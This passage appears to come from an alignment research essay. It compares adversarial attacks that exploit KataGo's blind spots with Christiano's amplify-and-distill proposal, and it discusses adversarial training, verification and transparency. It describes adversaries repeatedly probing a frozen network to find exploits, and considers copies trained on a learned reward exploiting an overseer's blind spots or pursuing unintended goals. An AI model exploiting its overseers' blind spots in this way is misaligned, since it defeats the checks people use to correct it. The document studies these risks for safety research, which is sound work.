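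DeepMind's DeepNash uses a learning rule that moves towards a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't have to train a separate opponent each time. It plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go is no obvious obstacle. But Tseng and colleagues did not test DeepNash's method or policy-space response oracles on rings.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, makes a smaller change to self-play. At the opponent's turns in the tree, the search works normally for the first few visits, then freezes the visit counts and draws every later reply at random in proportion to them:

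$$P(\text{reply } a) = \frac{n(a)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits before the freeze and $n(a)$ is how many of them went to $a$. The search therefore assumes an opponent who thinks only briefly, while it goes on looking deeper on its own turns. This resembles the way the adversaries in Go use the victim's network to predict replies. In self-play, the opponent is the program itself, so the games drift towards positions that the program misjudges at first glance.

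In one of Joshi's chess games, White pushes a pawn and reaches a position that the network rates as even (0.004), though its true value for White is about −0.82. An ordinary search would have avoided the move, so the position would never have entered the training data. Joshi used 1,000 visits per move and froze the visit counts after five. Joshi's search-contempt then played 100 games against an ordinary search that used random moves to get a similar mix of results. It won 37, drew 46 and lost 17, an advantage of about 70 Elo points.

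Joshi suggests that filling such gaps could make programs less vulnerable to adversaries, but did not train a network this way or attack one. The method can detect an error only if the longer search finds what the short one missed. A longer search might be enough for the gift attack, in which KataGo misjudges only two or three moves. The method looks much less promising for ring positions, where KataGo still chose losing moves after a billion visits.

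All the attacks described so far depend on a frozen victim, which the adversary can play hundreds of thousands of times until it finds something that works. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update the victim while adversaries are trying to learn an exploit. This would help most for a program that runs on a company's servers, but KataGo's networks are free to download, so an attacker can train in private against a copy that never changes. Even a program on a server could still lose to an attack developed against another program.

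KataGo already has a limited feature of this kind. Its release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe an experimental cache from October 2025 that is off by default. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a strong move there that it had missed, the cache makes the search far more likely to find that move when the user steps back to an earlier position. This helps people analyse games, but it does not change the network's weights, and it works only after someone has led the program to a position where it finds the move.

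### KataGo in 2026

The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are now old. KataGo's update log lists a strong new network in March 2026, which an outside contributor trained mostly on the project's public data. In April, the project added a larger network and began to use it for self-play. Version 1.17.0, released on July 29, was the first official version to support transformers, and according to the log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Self-play began to switch to transformers on August 25. By September 15, the developers reported that training was going well, but that training problems were probably still making the transformers weaker than they should be. The network with the highest reliable rating is now a transformer.

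There may be no published attack on any of these networks yet, and none appears in the log. This is only weak evidence that they are safe, because training an adversary takes hundreds of GPU-days and special software. Even in 2024, Tseng and colleagues passed over a larger KataGo network because their code did not support it. The new ratings don't show whether the networks are safe either, because they come only from games between KataGo networks.

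Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing the fool, with messy moves that the program follows passively until it collapses. His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which a financial news account posted on the Chinese platform ifeng. Ke said researchers had first beaten strong programs with very weak ones, and people then found they could do it too. He called this exploiting a bug rather than winning by real strength, and said it works even when the program gets nine handicap stones.

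This sounds like the cyclic attack, and the nine stones match Pelrine's 2023 result. But it is unclear from the item which program or version Ke meant, so it is not evidence that the 2026 networks are vulnerable. Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time. This is plausible because every similar program researchers have tested misjudges rings, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo for anyone to check.

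A month earlier, KataGo had lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, describes how Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points on July 21. Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game, which PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out.

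Shin is not known to have exploited a blind spot, so his win is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength. It suggests that the best human player can compete with the program when given two free moves at the start.

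## How far the comparison with amplify-and-distill holds

KataGo's blind spots matter for AI alignment only if Christiano's method, amplify-and-distill, could fail for similar reasons. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano matched AlphaGo Zero's training loop to amplify-and-distill part by part.

| Role | AlphaGo Zero | Christiano's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast system | A network that outputs move probabilities and a value | A weak policy that predicts what the whole system will decide |
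| Amplification | Tree search with 1,600 visits per move | Many calls to the weak policy, for example to split up a question and answer the pieces |
| Distillation | Training the network to predict the search policy | Training the weak policy to predict the amplified decision |
| Other training signal | The winner of each self-play game | None in the simplest version |

### Improvement without a reward function

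Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, usually set by a rule called a reward function. For most of what people want, nobody knows how to write an accurate reward function. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of users' reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes with long-term benefit to society. But a system that maximised it might manipulate people into giving high ratings.

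Christiano's hope was to replace the reward function with an improvement operator. If $I(\pi)$ is the policy that results from amplifying $\pi$, each round of training aims for

$$\pi_{t+1} \approx I(\pi_t),$$

and if the process settles down, it does so at a fixed point, where $\pi^* = I(\pi^*)$ and amplification no longer changes the policy. The designers never have to describe a good outcome. They only need a way to make decisions somewhat better without losing whatever made them trustworthy.

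AlphaGo Zero does not show that this can work without a reward, because its search relies on value estimates learned from games scored by the rules. A fixed point can also be a bad policy, because if a network and its search both choose the same losing move, training on the search's choices won't correct it. This is roughly what happened with KataGo and rings of stones.

Christiano cautioned that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. When the AI Alignment Forum republished the post in 2019, a commenter, Ofer, explained that this is because the search maximises whatever function it has, and if that function is slightly wrong, maximising it hard enough leads away from what people wanted. Go avoids the problem because winning is exactly what the designers want. For problems other than Go, Christiano suggested an operator that lets the policy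 think for longer. If the policy starts out close enough to aligned that it "wants" to be aligned, more thinking might make it both smarter and more aligned.

The post also contains a factual error, which a reader pointed out in 2026. It describes AlphaGo Zero's amplification as tree search plus a rollout to see who wins, but AlphaGo Zero had dropped rollouts. The argument still holds, because the network learns from a search that improves along with it. If anything, the correction makes Go a closer parallel. Rollouts would give each search a rough result from finished games. Without them, a search in the middle of a game depends almost entirely on the network's own estimates, much as an amplified question-answering system depends on its own answers.

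### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and two colleagues at OpenAI then tried the loop, which they called iterated amplification, on tasks where the network never received a reward or a correct final answer. A hand-written algorithm took the place of a person. It split each question into simpler ones, passed those to copies of the network, and combined the answers.

| Task | What the network has to find | How the algorithm splits the question | Calls to the algorithm |
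|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The item reached by following a table from item to item up to 63 times | Follow the table half as many times, twice over | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable that depends on other variables | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by a connected set of points | Find a point closer to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
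| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Find the first step and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all binary strings that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

In permutation powering, let $\sigma(x)$ be the item that the table gives for item $x$. To follow the table 13 times, the algorithm uses

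$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma\bigl(\sigma^{6}(\sigma^{6}(x))\bigr).$$

One copy of the network predicts the item six steps after $x$, and another starts from that answer and predicts the item six steps further on. A table lookup then gives the last step. This lookup is a *primitive question*, which always gets a correct answer, so errors can come only from the copies. The network is trained to give the final answer directly.

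At first the network answers at random, and the amplified system succeeds only on questions that lookups alone can answer, such as following the table two or three times. Once the network has learned those answers, the amplified system can use them to follow longer chains. Each round splits a question only once, because the copies answer their parts directly.

Amplification solved all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues compared it with ordinary supervised learning, in which the network trained on the correct answers. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But learning to split questions took far less data than learning to answer them from examples. Amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers.

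In permutation powering, where the researchers tracked both systems during training, the copy was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was in turn slightly less accurate than the copy was on questions one level easier, because it needed several correct answers at once. Suppose the copy gets 1% of the two- and three-step questions wrong, errors are independent, and nothing else goes wrong. Accuracy falls to 98% at the next level, and after four levels, at chains of 32 to 63 steps, it is

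$$0.99^{16} \approx 85\%.$$

Continued training on the easier questions limits this build-up.

These results show that the loop can be stable without a reward function, which AlphaGo Zero could not show, but not that people can split up difficult real questions or that a copy keeps anyone's values. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) called the work preliminary and said the training signal did not yet come from a human. The researchers also measured accuracy on randomly drawn questions, which is an average-case test, like an Elo rating, of the kind KataGo would have passed easily.

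### A game has a true winner

In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone eventually wins every game of Go, which stops the policy from drifting entirely away from reality. Even a game between two players who move at random has a winner, so it provides some information. A system that answers questions by consulting copies of itself gets no such result. Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

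Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher who critiqued the proposal at length in 2018, illustrated the same difference with an imaginary Go program. Suppose a network chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. A second network is trained to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, then runs from there, and the process repeats. No outside result ever shows whether the later states produce better Go, so the process can only reach the play that the original network would eventually have reached by running longer. Christiano accepted this limit but argued that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

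KataGo learned from the true results of its games and still misjudged rings of stones, because both players shared the error. Such failures are more worrying for amplify-and-distill, which has no game results to provide even this imperfect check.

Amplify-and-distill may have other checks. In the 2018 experiments, the primitive questions supplied facts that did not come from the network. For shortest paths, the algorithm used one to test whether the first step a copy proposed was next to the starting point, and rejected the answer if it was not. This test does not catch a possible step in the wrong direction. For a real question, the equivalent facts would be those a person can verify directly, and how much they constrain the final answer will vary greatly.

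### Looking ahead and splitting questions

A tree search uses its network at every position to estimate which moves are promising and who is winning, and it combines these estimates with a fixed formula. In amplification, the overseer decides what to ask in each call and how to use the answers, and the calls can be about completely different subjects.

Errors therefore spread differently. If a move has 1,000 visits, one wrong value estimate can shift its average by at most 0.002, so a search tolerates scattered mistakes but fails when many estimates are wrong in the same direction. When a question is split into a few parts, one wrong answer can ruin the result. FAR.AI, a research organisation involved in the attack on KataGo, writes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that if any part of the tree of questions triggers a blind spot, the bad answer can "infect"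 the rest.

On the other hand, designers can try to train the system on the subquestions it will generate. Christiano and colleagues chose their training questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing in training. AlphaZero-style programs mostly lack this coverage, since few of the positions inside a search tree become training examples. Outside toy tasks, however, designers would not know all the subquestions in advance. They could collect the ones that came up, but any class of questions that never came up would remain neglected, as rings were in KataGo's self-play.

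It is also unclear whether splitting a question preserves good intentions. Yudkowsky points out that a system made of trustworthy parts is not always trustworthy. He imagines a huge organisation in which each person works for one day on a small piece of a problem. The workers' good values cannot guide the organisation if none of them understands what it is doing. In the same way, a person who writes replies in Chinese by following rules for arranging the characters, without understanding them, cannot use those replies to say what they want.

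Christiano replied that his argument does not assume that good parts add up to a good whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so the task is to start with weak systems that do none of the harmful kinds and combine them without introducing any. He agreed that the plan fails if the parts together unwittingly carry out a harmful kind of optimisation. Go programs provide little evidence about this disagreement, because every call in a tree search serves the same known goal.

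### What a human overseer might notice

KataGo's search has no component that evaluates rings of stones better than its network does. In Christiano's proposal, the amplified system includes a person, and a person who plays Go can judge rings better than the network. If the network rated a nearly surrounded ring as safe, that person could reject the answer. The correction would become a training target even if no self-play game had exposed the mistake.

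This may be the best reason to expect amplify-and-distill to avoid some of KataGo's errors. But the person's share of the work shrinks quickly. Suppose that in every round the overseer is one person with two copies of the previous system, starting from a system that contributes nothing. After $n$ rounds, a perfect copy does the work of

$$2^n - 1$$

people. After ten rounds that is 1,023, of whom only one is the actual person in the latest round. The others are imitations, and any blind spot that the copying has introduced will affect many of them at once.

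Christiano and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, which saved the expert's time. This second network generated the main network's training data. The expert kept supplying fresh examples because the main network's answers changed during training and called for different responses. A human expert in the same role would review only a small sample, which might never include an error as rare as KataGo's.

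An overseer would also have to recognise the mistake. Amateurs can do this for rings because they understand the relevant part of Go better than KataGo does. Christiano wants the method for tasks too large for one person to judge, such as managing the security of a big computer network. On such a task, the overseer would rely on the copies' answers even to decide which parts to examine.

### Can distillation be made safe?

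In the 2019 discussion, Ofer objected that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe, whatever the quality of the system it learns from, and that making it safe looked like the hardest part of the whole approach. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied by pointing to three techniques that Christiano had proposed for avoiding the worst failures:

- Adversarial training uses an adversary to look for inputs on which the copy fails badly, then trains the copy on them.
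- Verification tries to prove that no input can cause a certain kind of failure.
- Transparency means examining the network's internal workings for signs that it would behave badly in other circumstances.

Christiano expected all three to be difficult. An adversary can always miss something. Verification requires an exact statement of what the network must never do, and a proof about an extremely complicated network. If developers repeatedly train away the failures they can see inside a network, hidden ones may remain. He hoped amplification would help, since an overseer much more capable than the copy would be better at finding and recognising the copy's failures.

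Ofer accepted that these techniques could be useful but thought the restrictions would make the resulting AI uncompetitive, because developers who put no safety limits on their methods would probably build something more capable. Supposing that OpenAI could build a general AI agent in $X$ years if it ignored safety, Ofer gave a 5% chance that building an aligned one with amplify-and-distill would take no more than $2X$ years, 30% for $10X$ and 60% for $100X$. These estimates assume a narrow version of the method, in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever makes that learning safe.

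Wei Dai thought that optimising for both safety and efficiency would probably yield less efficiency than optimising for efficiency alone, but was unsure whether to defer to more optimistic researchers such as Christiano. In 2017, Christiano had given perhaps a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents of one common type.

Some evidence shows that adversarial training and related defences reduce ordinary performance, by amounts that vary by field. In Go, nine rounds of adversarial training lowered KataGo's strength in ordinary play by only about 107 Elo points, so the program stayed competitive, but it was still vulnerable to attack. In image recognition, both the loss of performance and the remaining vulnerability were larger. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that one of the best methods with provable protection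 classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 91% for the best unprotected system. Its guaranteed accuracy fell to 54.6% if an attacker could make changes too small for a person to see.

With language models, Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to train a filter that would reject any story continuation in which someone gets injured. They trained it on failures that people found with a purpose-built tool. FAR.AI cites this work as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of adversarial training.

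In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45% that someone would solve it afterwards, and 35% that no one ever would. Even a solution that allowed many errors would count, as long as attackers could not practically use them to cause a catastrophe. Because the researchers expect most systems to stay vulnerable, they prefer to look for alignment methods that still work when some of their components fail.

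### Copies that are close but not exact

Yudkowsky's critique concerns copies that are slightly wrong. He considers the most interesting idea in the proposal to be that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as that person. But real training produces approximations, and how far they can be trusted depends on the type of error. A copy that behaved like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably be safe. One that could merely pass for human might have any flaw that a human judge would fail to detect. If the copy's outputs were only numerically close to the original's, Yudkowsky would expect intelligently chosen changes to quickly remove any assurance that it was trustworthy.

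He also argues that exact imitation is harder than superior performance. In Go, for example, it would be harder to build a program that imitates the 19th-century master Shūsaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference than to build one that beats him. AlphaZero-style training has demonstrated only superior play, the easier of the two. In Hex, a distilled network beat the slow search it had learned from, yet it chose the same move as the search only about half the time. That difference hardly matters for winning games, but it could matter a great deal if the purpose of copying were to preserve the overseer's judgement.

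It is also hard to check that a system does what it should and nothing else. Testing whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube is easy, but showing that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit phone signals is much harder. An exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem because it would contain nothing that the person did not, but an approximate imitation might contain something extra.

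Christiano agreed that exact imitation is unrealistic and said that his approach does not depend on it. He expects the copies to make many mistakes. These mistakes can make the copies less capable, but must not make them pursue something harmful. To ensure this, he relies on an overseer that can see into the copy's reasoning and on techniques such as the three above. He wrote that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed.

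The two also disagreed about how robust trained networks can become, which can be partly tested in Go. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles", ordinary-looking inputs on which they depart from what their designers intended, and did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that adversarial training would probably make a network robust if it had enough capacity and data, though he was talking about small changes to images. The Go results fit Yudkowsky's expectation better. After nine rounds of adversarial training, the adversary was still finding rings that the victim misjudged and an amateur would not. A much larger network might still do better.

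### From mistakes in Go to changes in goals

The inference from Go to alignment rests on several claims, and Go supports some of them much better than others.

A low average loss can hide serious errors on rare inputs. This is well supported, and the arithmetic behind it isn't specific to Go. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the corresponding point about alignment. If developers simply include acceptable behaviour in the training objective, they get an average-case guarantee that holds only while the system's inputs resemble those in training.

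Another is that amplification may fail to correct the copy's errors because it is built from the copy. Here it matters whether the errors are random or tied to particular inputs. If three copies each give a wrong answer 1% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong in about 0.03% of cases. But if a question hits a blind spot and each copy is wrong 90% of the time, the vote is wrong 97% of the time:

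$$3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.9^3 = 0.972.$$

Christiano separates reliability amplification, which addresses random failures, from security amplification, which addresses inputs that reliably cause failures. KataGo's treatment of rings is a clear example of a reliable failure. But search repaired other errors, including the premature passes and most of the sacrifices that Leela's network missed. The Go results therefore show that an amplifier *can* share its copy's blind spots, but not how often a different amplifier would.

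The errors also matter only if they come up. KataGo's errors about rings hardly affected it until someone trained an opponent to exploit them, so the risk depends partly on whether anything pushes an aligned system towards its own blind spots. For amplification by imitation, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates this incentive as low, because the system gains nothing from misleading its own copies and has a reason to avoid questions that they would answer badly. The essay still puts the overall risk at medium, because a system that knows itself well could also exploit itself easily.

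The incentive is much stronger if the copy is trained to maximise the overseer's approval rather than to imitate its answers. Christiano and colleagues expected to need something like this for many important applications. They would learn a reward function from the amplified system, then train the copy to maximise it. The copy would then be in a similar position to the adversaries in Go, which also trained against a fixed network and improved by finding whatever it misjudged. FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for alignment methods that train on a learned reward. The attacks on KataGo may therefore be more relevant to this version of amplify-and-distill than to the version that resembles AlphaZero.

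The comparison is weakest when extended from skill to goals. The Go experiments don't show distillation changing what a program is trying to achieve. KataGo played to win before and after each round of training, and its errors made it worse at winning. Christiano calls such failures benign, even when an attacker can exploit them. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but uses its abilities for an unintended purpose. He doubts that anyone can eliminate all benign failures, or needs to.

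The closest thing to a change of purpose in these programs is the chess network whose middle layers identified a winning sacrifice but whose final output was a quieter move. Its search selected the sacrifice, so the network had acquired a bias toward safe moves that was absent from the search it was trained to copy. But favoring safe moves helps win most games, so this still looks like a rule of thumb applied in a position where it fails.

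Even so, there is a good argument for extending the lesson to amplify-and-distill. The rules of Go fix the goal, so training affects only how well the program pursues it, whereas a network trained by amplify-and-distill also has to learn the goal. Christiano and colleagues explain that what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how a person combines the parts, and they want the network to learn this along with the necessary skills. If the overseer makes a value judgement only in unusual cases, it affects the average loss as little as a rare capture in Go does, and distillation could lose it just as easily. FAR.AI's researchers also chose Go as a hard target, because a Go program's purpose is to resist opponents and because they expected search to make exploitation harder.

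Christiano, however, gives reasons for optimism. Judging every ring of stones correctly requires a network to learn an intricate boundary between groups that live and groups that die, whereas avoiding irreversible harm may be a much simpler requirement, which a system could meet with a wide margin while getting many other things wrong. People could then retrain it on its ordinary mistakes as they appeared, as KataGo's developers did.

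He also argues that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that training makes a network intelligent only in ways it uses on the training inputs. Whatever produced the failure would therefore have to be active in some form during ordinary training, where researchers might find it. KataGo's play around rings is consistent with this, since unfamiliar positions made it incompetent without giving it a new aim. An objection raised in the same debate is that a system trusted with large tasks could cause a catastrophe through many small decisions that all err in the same direction, even if no single decision looks dangerous. KataGo loses its rings in much this way, over dozens of moves that it rates as reasonable.

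Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are even more optimistic about imitation. They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including two by Yudkowsky and one by Christiano, and explain why they think each one fails. But their conclusion is about imitating humans, and only the first round of amplify-and-distill imitates a human working alone. Later copies imitate a person working with many earlier copies, so the conclusion applies to them only if that combination is as safe as a human.

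AlphaZero-style programs could test more directly whether values survive distillation. In 2017, Christiano suggested building candidate amplification methods into AlphaGo Zero's architecture to see what works. Researchers could, for instance, make the search refuse a certain kind of winning move that comes up in one game in a thousand, and train a network on the search's choices. They could then train an adversary to find positions in which the network plays the forbidden move. This rule would be much simpler than a human value, but losing it would be a failure to preserve what the overseer wanted rather than a failure of skill.
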